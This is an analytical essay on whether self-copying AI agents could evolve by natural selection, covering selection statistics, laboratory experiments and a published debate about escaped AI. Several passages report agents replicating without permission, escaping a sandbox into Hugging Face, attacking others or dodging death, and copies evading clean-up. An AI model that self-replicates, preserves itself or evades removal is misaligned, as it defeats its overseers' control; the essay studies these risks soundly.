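Godfrey-Smith's definition includes designed changes, while Hintze's narrower one does not. In practice, blind and deliberate change can overlap. The program that altered the game instructions in Hintze's lineage chose letters at random, but its designer had directed it to the part where changes were safe. An agent's deliberate edit can also turn out to be harmful.

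If designed changes count, a test can let agents edit their copies, but researchers have to separate the effect of the edits from the effect of selection. Suppose 100 agents each rewrite their copy's prompt so that the copy checks for disk space, and each leaves one fertile copy. The whole population acquires the habit in one generation through design rather than selection, since no agent left more descendants than another.

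If only blind changes count, researchers have to stop agents from making purposeful edits to their copies, or show that the edits do not respond to the agents' needs. To check the edits, they could collect some from agents on machines with small disks and some from agents with slow connections, then test every edit under both conditions. If edits from small-disk machines help mainly on small disks, the changes were not blind.

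Under the narrower definition, a population could fail the test because its agents redesign their copies effectively, even if it is adapting faster than blind variation would allow. A negative result therefore wouldn't show that the population isn't adapting.

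## Telling selection from chance and from human choice

If the note about checking for free disk space spreads from 10% of a population of agents to 60%, natural selection is only one possible explanation.

| Reason the note spreads | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The note prevents failed transfers, so agents that have it leave more fertile copies | Give it to unrelated agents and count their fertile copies |
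| Selection by a person or scoring program | A program copies the agents with the best test scores, and the note raises scores | Stop the scoring and see whether the advantage remains |
| Drift | Agents with the note happened to run when more machines were free | Repeat the experiment from the same start |
| Hitchhiking | The note is in the same file as a better startup script | Pass on the note without the script |
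| Biased changes | Most agents write the same note for themselves | Choose parents at random and see whether the note still spreads |

Chance, natural selection and human choice can act at the same time. Natural selection and a scoring program both favour some agents because of their traits, and Darwin compared nature to breeders who choose which animals reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* cites the philosopher Roberta Millstein's description of selection as a "discriminate sampling process". For AI agents, the practical difference is whether a person or program ranks them and chooses which ones to copy. Under natural selection, an agent instead leaves more copies because of what it does in its surroundings.

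In drift, an agent's traits don't affect how many copies it leaves. Scholars agree that drift is the chance element in evolution but still argue about its exact definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*.

### Counting fertile descendants

An agent's fitness is the number of fertile copies it can expect to leave in a given environment. If one agent makes ten copies, one of them fertile, and another makes four, three of them fertile, the second has done better, although counting all copies would rank the first higher.

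Fitness is an expected number of copies because equally fit agents can make very different numbers of copies by chance. If every agent gets three attempts to copy itself and each attempt succeeds 33% of the time, about 30% of agents make no copies and 4% make three. Researchers therefore have to average over many agents with the same modification to estimate their fitness.

Researchers also have to compare agents in similar surroundings. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Selection* defines natural selection as differences in reproduction that result from differences in fitness "within a common selective environment". An agent that copies itself more often only because it runs on a faster machine is not fitter than an identical agent on a slower one.

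### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that divides any change in the average value of a trait in a population into two parts. One part comes from differences in how many offspring parents leave, and the other from differences between parents and their offspring.

Let z be a parent's trait, which is 1 if the agent has the modification and 0 if it doesn't. Let q be the parent's share of its own generation, q′ the share of the next generation that descends from it, and z′ the average trait among its offspring. The change in the average is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z gives the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives:

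change in average trait = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

The first sum is the selection term, which gives the change that would occur if all offspring were exactly like their parents. The second is the transmission term, which covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents.

In a hypothetical population of four agents, each agent stops running after it reproduces. Two have a modification and leave three copies each, while the other two leave one copy each. One of the modified agents' six copies loses the modification.

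| Agent | Modified (z) | Copies | Share of parents (q) | Share of next generation (q′) | Share of its copies that are modified (z′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 25% | 37.5% | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 25% | 37.5% | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 0 |

A and B each increase their share by 12.5 points, so the selection term is +25 points. If every copy had kept the modification, carriers would have risen from 50% to 75%. The transmission term is 37.5% × (2/3 − 1), or −12.5 points. Adding the two terms gives a rise from 50% to 62.5%, which matches a direct count of five modified copies out of eight.

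Researchers often write the same equation with each parent's number of copies, w:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(wΔz) ÷ w̄

Here w̄ is the mean number of copies, Δz is z′ − z, and E means the average over all parents. In the example, w̄ is 2 and the covariance is 1.5 − (2 × 0.5), or 0.5, so the selection term is again 0.25. When no copy gains or loses the modification, only the covariance term remains, as *The Price equation program* (2018) explains for traits scored 0 or 1.

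The transmission term gives more weight to parents with more copies, as *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) also notes. Suppose one modified agent makes five copies that all lose the modification, and another makes one copy that keeps it. The average transmission rate of the two parents is one half, but only one of the six copies has the modification. Measuring copy fidelity only in agents that rarely reproduce could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of fidelity across the population.

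Selection and transmission can also cancel each other out. If two of the six copies lost the modification, the transmission term would be −25 points and carriers would stay at 50%. The philosopher Samir Okasha would still call this natural selection, while definitions in Lewontin's tradition usually require the population to change. Experimenters should report both terms, because a population that doesn't seem to be evolving may be under strong selection that is offset by poor copying.

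With one loss in six and the same numbers of copies in every generation, carriers would rise from 50% to 62.5%, then 69.4%, and eventually settle at 75%, where selection adds 15 percentage points per generation and copying errors remove as many.

Those later figures depend on further assumptions, because the Price equation describes a change between two generations and cannot by itself predict the next change. Frank quotes critics who call the equation a tautology. He agrees that it is a mathematical equivalence, but argues that separating selection from everything else is useful.

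The criticism matters for experiments on agents because the selection term measures only how strongly the modification was associated with the number of copies, so a positive term does not prove natural selection. The term would still be +25 points if A and B had left more copies through luck, because a program preferred them, or because they also had a better startup script.

### How far chance can move a population

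In the four-agent example, two agents left three copies each and two left one each. There are six ways to choose which two agents do better, so a useless modification would produce the same result one time in six. With 20 agents, half of them modified, the ten modified agents would be exactly the ten that left more copies by chance only once in 184,756 times.

The size of the population also determines how much drift to expect. If a program keeps the population at N agents and draws every new agent's parent at random, the typical change in a modification's share over one generation is

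√(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

where p is its current share. Starting at 50%, that is 25 points for four agents, 11 points for 20, and 5 points for 100. These changes add up over the generations until the modification takes over or disappears.

Chance can also eliminate useful changes. According to a standard formula from population genetics, a change that starts in one of 100 agents and raises fitness by 10% dies out about 82% of the time. Its disappearance in a single run is therefore poor evidence that it was useless.

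### Controls for selection

Running several populations from the same founder is the most direct way to detect drift. With ten populations, a neutral modification that starts at 50% in each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking over all of them. Repetition doesn't rule out biased changes, because agents that tend to write a certain note will write it in every population.

An experiment therefore also needs populations in which a program picks the parents at random. The agents still copy and change their files as usual, but their traits no longer affect which agents reproduce. Any trait that increases consistently in these populations does so because of the changes the agents make.

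Neutral markers, such as random numbers kept out of the model's input, provide another comparison. A marker can't help an agent reproduce, so when parents are chosen at random, its spread shows how much drift to expect. When parents aren't chosen at random, a marker can hitchhike, meaning that if a useful modification takes over the population, so does every marker in the agent that first had it. A marker that spreads much faster than drift can explain therefore suggests that something else in its lineage is under selection.

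Researchers can measure the size of an advantage by making founders and descendants compete. Biologists who study bacteria freeze some of the founders, thaw them many generations later and grow them together with their descendants. Saving an agent's files is easier. A common measure of relative fitness divides one group's growth by the other's:

relative fitness = ln(D₁ ÷ D₀) ÷ ln(A₁ ÷ A₀)

D₀ and D₁ are the numbers of descendants at the start and end, and A₀ and A₁ are the corresponding numbers of ancestors. If ten ancestors become 20 while ten descendants become 40, the descendants have a relative fitness of 2. Both groups need neutral markers so that researchers can tell their copies apart, and some trials should swap the markers in case the markers themselves affect fitness.

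### Random parents in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used both replicate populations and randomly chosen parents with language-model agents. Each population had 20 agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

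Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In another, it paid no fine for wrong answers but paid one unit for every token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a program picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Sonnet rewrite that parent's prompt for a new agent. Sonnet's instructions were only to vary the prompt and did not mention accuracy or cost.

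In the control populations, the program removed two agents at random every round and also chose the parents of their replacements at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per task, first and last round | Founders with surviving lineages, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
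| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Random removal and random parents | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the first market and by 29 points in the controls, where parents were chosen at random, so selection may not explain the market's whole rise. The rise in the controls was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out that Sonnet's rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, which improves the answers. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market than in the controls. The controls may overstate the effect of rewriting, since they went through 480 rewrites over the ten runs, compared with 186 in that market.

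The controls also show how much drift alone can change a population. After 25 rounds with no selection, only about a third of the founders still had descendants, and the largest lineage averaged 32% of the population. Chance alone can therefore explain a lineage growing from one agent in 20 to a third of the population. When tokens cost money, the largest lineage averaged 93%, and in eight of ten runs all the final agents descended from a single founder.

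Accuracy fell in the token market even though the rules didn't reward wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, because the model is better at arithmetic when it writes out its working. Some of the surviving prompts told the agent to be "a silent calculator". This single instruction, to show no working, made agents use fewer tokens and also made them less accurate. Hitchhiking is different because it involves two separate traits that happen to be in the same agent, such as a useful script and a useless note that could be removed from the same file.

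Pilgrim and colleagues compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic score. A scoring program carried out the selection by choosing the parents and making the copies, although the agents never learned the rules. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that the changes in their experiment on cooperation could have come from the way models rewrite strategies. The control populations in Pilgrim and colleagues' design address this weakness.

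### Tierra and Avida

Self-copying programs evolved by natural selection in computers long before language models existed. Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs competed for memory and processor time. He started it with one 80-instruction program that copied itself. Ray introduced random errors, and when memory filled up, the system removed mostly old and faulty programs. He set the programs no task and did not score them.

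Shorter programs appeared, including parasites of about 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and reproduced by running the copying code of neighbouring programs. Some of these hosts then evolved resistance. When Ray put such parasites in a memory without hosts, they couldn't reproduce, which confirmed how they had been spreading. A competition between ancestor and descendant can therefore mislead researchers who don't also test each one alone, since a parasite may multiply quickly in a mixed population but not at all without its ancestor.

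In Avida, which Chris Adami and others developed in the 1990s, programs copied themselves and received extra processor time for performing logical operations. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski and colleagues started 50 populations from a founder that could copy itself but could not perform any of the operations. The most complex operation evolved in 23 of them. In 50 further populations, only that operation earned extra time, and none evolved it. The comparison showed that the evolution of the complex operation depended on rewards for simpler ones.

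Avida combines natural selection with human choice. The programs reproduced by themselves and the faster ones left more offspring, but the researchers decided which operations would make a program faster. Tierra is closer to pure natural selection because a program's success depended only on copying itself.

### A hundred models with a fixed budget

Hintze ran a similar experiment with small language models that write the text that trains their offspring. His minimal founder copied itself too accurately to leave much room for improvement, so he started with one that copied itself poorly. Only 5.5% of that founder's offspring were exact copies.

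The founder's text included 48 lines, each containing a small sum. Together, these lines set five features of the offspring: the model's width, its number of layers, the maximum number of training steps, the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) and the error level at which training stops. Damage to one of these lines usually changed a feature slightly instead of breaking the program, so mutations could improve copying gradually.

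Each generation had 100 places, and every model in it received a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Building the model itself used up C trillion of them, and each of its offspring cost one trillion more. A working model therefore had

number of offspring = 40 − C, rounded down

Hintze's software pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation, and only the budget ranked the models. The software did not check whether the offspring worked, so a model that produced many broken ones wasted places on them.

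After 16 generations, working models made exact copies 92% of the time. All 88 working models in the last generation had the same two mutations, which had both appeared in the first three generations.

| Model | Cost of building it (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| First mutation, generation 2 | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| Both mutations, generation 3 | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

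The first mutation made the model slightly wider, so it needed more compute and its carrier had fewer offspring than the founder. The mutation still spread because far more of those offspring were exact copies. The second mutation raised the learning rate, which made copying more accurate and reduced the compute it required.

This is good evidence of natural selection, but it comes from one population, and Hintze describes no neutral markers or populations with randomly chosen parents. Drift could also have been strong early on, because only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked in generations 1 to 3. The count of exact copies is more convincing than the spread, because at the founder's rate of 5.5%, chance would almost never produce 12 exact copies out of 21.

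The experiment can't fully rule out hitchhiking within each mutation. Both mutations deleted a line break, which merged two lines and disabled both of them. The second mutation therefore changed both the learning rate and the error level at which training stops. Either change could have improved copying. Hintze would have to build models with only one of the changes to find out how much each contributed.

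### When speed was the score

In an earlier run with the same founder, Hintze's software chose parents with probability proportional to how quickly they replicated, measured as 1/C. The population did well by that measure until a mutant lost the lines that controlled its training. Its model learned almost nothing, so it was very quick to build. In generation 17, this mutant filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

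Under the fixed budget, the same mutant would have made nearly 40 offspring, the most of any model, but all would have been sterile. Its fitness would have been zero and its lineage would have ended with them, while other models continued. The score caused the extinction by giving almost every place to a sterile model.

### Three long lineages

Following populations for hundreds of generations would have taken too many resources, so Hintze also ran three single lineages. In each one, a program compared several offspring of the current model, picked one as the next parent and discarded the rest. The chosen offspring always replaced the parent, even if all the offspring were worse.

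The text in one lineage included a shortened version of Ambrose Bierce's story *Moxon's Master*, which the models copied but never used. Another included 100 facts, and its models also learned to answer questions about them. For both, the program scored each model by

F = A² ÷ C

where A is the share of its offspring that worked and C is the cost of building a model. Squaring A makes F proportional to the number of working grandchildren per unit of computing, since a grandchild requires two successful rounds of copying. Neither the story's wording nor the answers affected the score.

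In the story lineage, the number of operations needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. The models lost attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate one part of a text to another, because they could reproduce a fixed text without it. The story also lost its title, and some of its words became misspelt. After 300 steps, its measured difference in meaning from the original was 0.25, where 0 means no difference.

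Two deletions also shortened the story from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. These may not have been drift, since copying a shorter text uses fewer resources, which the score rewarded. Selection can therefore act on a text's length even when its wording is neutral.

No improvement appeared in the lineage with the facts. Over 300 steps, 26 of its 100 lines of facts changed, mostly in the question part, and the model could then answer 84 of the original questions, down from all 100. Copying stayed accurate enough for the lineage to continue, but nothing prevented errors in the facts from accumulating.

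The third lineage played the block-catching game, and its program selected only for the game score. At each step, the program sampled 20 offspring and continued with the best player that could itself produce a working offspring. The founder handled 47.5% of the trials correctly. The lineage reached 80% at step 8, 90% at step 41 and a perfect score at step 107, after 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. The best possible player without memory gets 77.5%, and the perfect player's score fell to 50% when Hintze disabled its memory, so the lineage had evolved to use memory.

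Hintze also ran the same selection procedure 30 times on the game instructions alone, with an ordinary program making the mutations. Those runs improved about as fast as the runs with the language model. The language model therefore supplied and copied the variation successfully but did not speed up the search.

The replication code got worse because the score didn't include the computation used for copying. At step 2, a mutation damaged the rule for ending training, which roughly doubled the computation per copy from 11.5 to 23.1 trillion operations. Another mutation later reduced the variety of game instructions that the models could write. Hintze calls these changes drift. But in a lineage with only one parent at a time, the chosen offspring passes on all its mutations together. The damaged rule could therefore have hitchhiked, meaning it was passed on because the same offspring had a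 better set of game instructions. A single lineage isn't enough to tell drift from hitchhiking.

| Hintze's run | What determined which models reproduced | Kind of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Population with a fixed budget | How many working offspring each model produced | Natural selection in an artificial environment |
| Population rewarded for speed | A program drew parents by their speed | Imposed score that ignored fertility |
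| Lineages with the story and the facts | A program picked the offspring with the best A² ÷ C | Imposed score designed to approximate fitness |
| Lineage with the game | A program picked the best player with a working offspring | Imposed score for a task |

Only the first run shows natural selection. The others are useful evidence of what selection can do with these models, including how quickly it can improve a trait and how little it preserves anything the score doesn't measure.

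### Agents that reproduced without being told to

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Their agents lost one unit of energy by staying still, two by moving and 150 by reproducing. They gained 50 units from each energy source and died when they ran out.

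The prompt said that agents could reproduce but didn't tell them to. In a run with GPT-4o-mini and plenty of energy, they reproduced anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps with few deaths. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects an "intrinsic" drive to reproduce. However, the prompt listed reproduction as one of only six actions and showed each agent the names of its parent and descendants. Agents that picked actions at random would also reproduce once they had enough energy, so a comparison with such agents would help show how strong the tendency was.

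Most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, but a substantial minority first built up much larger reserves. Early reproducers should leave more descendants when there is enough food, so selection could act on the timing of reproduction if offspring inherited it.

Masumori and Ikegami do not describe any difference that passed from parent to offspring. All the agents in the run had the same model and system prompt, and each kept only its notes from the last three steps. The researchers point out that the different strategies arose from identical starting conditions. Without evidence of inheritance, the experiment shows reproduction and variation but not evolution.

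The notes could still have carried a strategy if offspring started with their parent's notes. In one example from the study, an agent writes almost the same note three times in a row, so a note can last longer than three steps if the agent keeps repeating it. To test for inheritance, researchers could compare the energy at which parents and their offspring reproduce. As with shared machines, they would have to place the offspring at random, so that parents and offspring don't reproduce at similar energies just because they live near the same food.

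In other runs, some models attacked agents for their energy or abandoned a task to avoid dying. Masumori and Ikegami attribute these behaviours to the human writing in the models' training data. Selection among the agents can't explain them, since many appeared in short trials with only one or two agents and no generations.

A small change to the experiment could add the inheritance it lacks. If agents with two different models shared one world and every offspring kept its parent's model, the model would be an inherited difference, and researchers could compare how many fertile descendants each group left.

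## Could AI agents outside the laboratory evolve by natural selection?

Hintze's fixed-budget experiment is evidence that natural selection can act on language models that copy themselves. But Hintze supplied the computing power and could stop the population at any time. Outside the laboratory, agents would have to find their own machines, and the owners of those machines would try to remove them.

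The argument that agents could evolve under those conditions has four premises:

1. Some agents will reproduce without human permission.
2. Their copies will differ in ways that later copies inherit.
3. Those differences will affect how many copies persist.
4. People will not control reproduction well enough to override that effect.

The idea dates to 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would eventually hold "real supremacy" over the world. The recent debate began with a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

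Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks applies Lewontin's three principles to AI systems in a competitive economy. The systems differ, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks argues that evolution usually produces selfish organisms, and that the conditions that favour cooperation, such as kinship, are unlikely to hold for advanced AI. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents outperform their rivals' agents, and he expects those agents to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". On his account, agents don't have to copy themselves, because people copy them under competitive pressure.

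The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a different case in the journal PNAS in April 2026. They define "evolvable AI" as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes two settings. In a "breeder" setting, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" setting, selection comes from the environment and human control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example.

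Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore think that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's criticism, agrees that the debate about AI risk has focused too much on human-level intelligence.

### Reproducing without permission

Experiments have shown that agents can copy themselves when told to, but there is less evidence that they would do so unasked. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite two studies as evidence that the danger is close. They say that Pan and colleagues' 2025 tests found self-replication "without explicit prompting", and that the Palisade tests found unauthorised self-copying.

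The Palisade tests are weak evidence for this premise because the prompt told the agent to replicate. Copying without being asked would be stronger evidence, but the agents in Pan and colleagues' study had direct access to the place where the copy would run, so the study can't show whether a lineage could continue elsewhere. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts, but more than half the models in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* tried to replicate under operational pressure, so the tendency seems to depend heavily on the situation.

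In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. The agents set up many short-lived sandboxes, which a reader's comment on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* describes as a replication strategy. The attack shows agents acting well beyond their permission, but a sandbox that only carries out an agent's commands is not its offspring, just as a sub-agent is not.

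Agents may not need any inclination to spread, since a person could release one and tell it to. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry, one of the argument's main critics, finds it plausible that self-copying AI is "bound to happen at some point" outside human control, through an accident or a malicious release. He therefore accepts this premise as a prediction, although shortages of suitable machines and money could still keep R below 1.

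### Differences that copies inherit

Agents' prompts and notes change in ordinary use, and copies can inherit those changes. The critics ask how closely this process would resemble evolution in nature. Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The table applies their comparison to the experiments on self-copying agents and models.

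| Feature | Typical Darwinian population | Self-copying AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Exact for files, less accurate when a model restates a prompt or notes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Anything from a reworded sentence to a different model |
| Effect of a small change | Usually small | Often harmless in a prompt, but usually fatal in Hintze's program code |
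| Source of inherited traits | One or two parents | The parent, other agents and public downloads |
| Reason for success | Mostly the organism's own traits | Partly the agent's traits, partly whether it finds a suitable machine |
| Foresight | None | People or agents can redesign the copies |

Natural selection can still produce adaptation when developers share improvements between lineages, though sharing makes descent harder to trace. Bacteria often exchange genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that bacteria often exchange genes, but argue that selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements.

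Deliberate redesign matters more. Boudry and Friederich think it makes the process less Darwinian. Steels worries about it because AI can pass on what it has learned and improve by design instead of waiting for useful accidents. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". Both views can be right, since a population may adapt quickly without depending much on blind variation.

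Boudry and Friederich also doubt that highly intelligent AI systems would leave their own evolution to chance. Such systems might plan their successors, so escaping human control wouldn't necessarily lead to blind evolution.

Selection can act between lineages even when the agents in each lineage plan every change to their copies. Suppose one lineage designs its copies to do careful work and another designs its copies to spread. If each agent in the first leaves two copies that go on to reproduce and each agent in the second leaves three, the second lineage's share of the population will grow. Starting from equal numbers, it would reach 98% after ten generations. Planning could prevent this only if the lineages agreed to limit their reproduction or one of them controlled all the machines.

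### When removal favours the hardest to remove

An inherited difference might help an agent find machines, avoid faulty transfers or escape detection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give most weight to escaping detection. They compare attempts to control evolving AI with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave resistant ones to multiply. Any clean-up that fails to remove every copy favours those that can evade it.

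How much this matters depends on when the clean-up starts. Suppose each agent makes four copies and the clean-up removes 90% of them before they reproduce. R, the average number of copies per agent that survive to reproduce, is then 0.4, and the population shrinks. Now suppose one copy in 1,000 has an inherited change that lets half of its carriers escape. Carriers have an R of 2, so their numbers can grow.

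If the clean-up starts when there are ten agents, none of which has the change, the chance that a resistant lineage becomes established is about 3%. With 100 agents it is 26%, and with 1,000 it is 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same clean-up tool can work on a small outbreak and fail on a large one.

Boudry accepts that escaped AI would probably be very hard to eradicate, but he doubts that it would be catastrophic. His closest comparison is computer viruses. A new virus may have an advantage for a while, but defenders update their protection before it reaches every computer. This contest between viruses and defenders has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. A comment on Boudry's website describes the contest as a natural experiment that has been running since the 1980s.

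The record of computer viruses is good evidence that software can spread for years without taking over, but weaker evidence about software that evolves. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because the copies don't vary. Some viruses do change their own code, as Boudry notes, but changing code to disguise a program is much more limited than finding a new way to spread.

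The more important changes in computer viruses have usually come from people writing new ones. *Contagion on the Internet* (Wassenaar and Blaser, 2002) describes viruses and defences adapting to each other until they reach an equilibrium, with human programmers working on both sides. Attacks could change faster if an agent could find new weaknesses and pass on what it learned. Defenders could use AI too, and Boudry expects them to need well-behaved AI systems to hunt the escaped ones. We can't tell from the history of viruses which side would gain more.

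Boudry also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey. This is a reason to doubt that escaped AI would cause human extinction, but it does not rule out very serious harm. By his count, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

### Who controls reproduction?

Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI systems with domesticated animals. A population is domesticated if people control which members reproduce, and it "goes feral" if it regains that control. Developers decide which AI systems to release, change or discard. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild and produced it.

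This comparison shows a gap in Hendrycks's argument. Lewontin's principles cover breeding as well as natural selection, but breeding doesn't usually produce selfishness. Many dogs are gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive ones or stopped them from reproducing. Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. That is reasonable when asking whether a population evolves, but the difference matters for predicting which traits will spread.

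Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Breeders have produced aggressive dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what people select for.

Hendrycks answers that competition will force people to select dangerous traits. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some risky technologies safer. Airlines lose customers after accidents, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear reactors have also become safer, partly through regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has more uses than a reactor, can fail in more ways and is harder to understand. Another difference is that a faulty agent that copies itself may keep spreading after people discover the fault, while regulators can ground a faulty aircraft, which will not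 build more aircraft.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, and its users may select for attention, profit or the ability to avoid filters. The three say this resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, so selection by many people with different aims still counts as breeding. He thinks the variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. He says that if some people breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes designed to be addictive.

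Boudry's answer holds for the traits of AI in general. But a single mistake by any one of many developers could let an agent escape. If 1,000 developers each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of accidentally releasing a self-copying agent, the chance of at least one release in a year would be about 63%.

The objection about intelligence is harder to judge. Farmers select for traits like milk or the size of corn stalks, which don't affect their control over the animal or plant. Developers select for cognitive ability, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say will close the gap in ability that makes control possible. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. That is a good reply to the claim that ability automatically creates a wish to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can run commands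 on a network could be much harder to stop if somebody told it to spread, even without such a wish.

Control also depends on noticing dangerous systems. Müller and colleagues argue that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Even if a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which would mean about 300 failures in a million uses.

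Boudry replies that breeders selected dogs by their visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But breeding has also produced failures, such as the potato varieties he and Friederich mention, which turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Growers could stop planting a poisonous potato, but a rare failure in a self-copying agent might let it escape.

### The exchange in PNAS

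In July 2026, PNAS published a letter by Boudry arguing that AI was not yet a Darwinian threat, along with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Boudry's essay about the brooms is a longer version of the letter.

| Boudry's point | Reply | How far it answers him |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous Darwinian process is not close | Agents can already copy themselves, and their abilities are improving fast | Partly: the studies show ability, but not a population that sustains itself |
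| People still control which AI systems reproduce | Tests of behaviour can miss rare failures | Partly: it gives a reason to doubt the control, but no evidence that people have lost it |
| Deceptive behaviour comes from training, not evolution | Deception gives AI leverage over people, whatever its origin | Yes, as far as escape is concerned, but it doesn't show that deception would increase over generations |
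| The COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild, unlike AI | The comparison was about dangers that people knew of beforehand and could have regulated | It clarifies the comparison and accepts the difference |

Boudry's point about deception, in the third row, is that language models only appear to deceive, because their future spread does not depend on fooling anyone. In moths whose wing patterns deceive predators, by contrast, better deception has led to more offspring. This distinction helps in working out whether deception evolved, but it is less useful to someone trying to contain an agent, since a false answer can mislead them even if the agent gains nothing from it.

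He and Friederich had made a related point about AI that pretends to be obedient so that people will keep it. Such an AI must already have the selfish aims it hides, so its pretence can't explain how natural selection produced them. For selection to produce selfish aims this way, slightly more deceptive systems would have to reproduce more over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them.

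The reply does not address the arguments in Boudry's essay that selection by many breeders is not the same as blind selection and that defenders have contained computer viruses for decades. Omitting the virus comparison is more serious because that comparison challenges the inference that uncontrolled evolution would lead to catastrophe.

Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that this principle can ignore a technology's benefits, and blames it for deaths from air pollution where countries rejected nuclear power. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree more about the size and timing of the danger than about the ban. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*,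 say that regulators would first need measurable thresholds.

### Do today's models already form a Darwinian population?

If breeding counts as selection, existing families of models might already be evolving. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) sets out when this would be true. He treats a whole trained model as the organism. Training the model counts as its development, and it reproduces when someone uses it as the basis for another, for example by fine-tuning it or training a successor. The inherited trait is the set of situations for which the model makes different predictions.

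Families of models form a Darwinian population under four conditions:

- Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, design, training method or data.
- Inherited changes make models differ in what they can tell apart.
- The more successful a model is in use, the more likely people are to keep it, copy it or build on it.
- Success depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks.

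The family trees on Hugging Face show plenty of inheritance and variation, and developers probably build on models that work well. At least some families therefore seem likely to meet the conditions for evolution by selection. But developers choose the parents, start the training and pay for it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would define this as a breeder setting, so it can't show that agents would evolve without human control.

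Dalla Riva's mathematics can predict where such a population is heading only under stricter conditions. A model's fitness must not depend on which other models exist, its chance of becoming a parent must be proportional to its fitness, and the tasks that determine success must stay roughly the same. A commercial market is unlikely to meet these conditions. For example, many developers may build on a model this year and none next year because a competitor has released something better.

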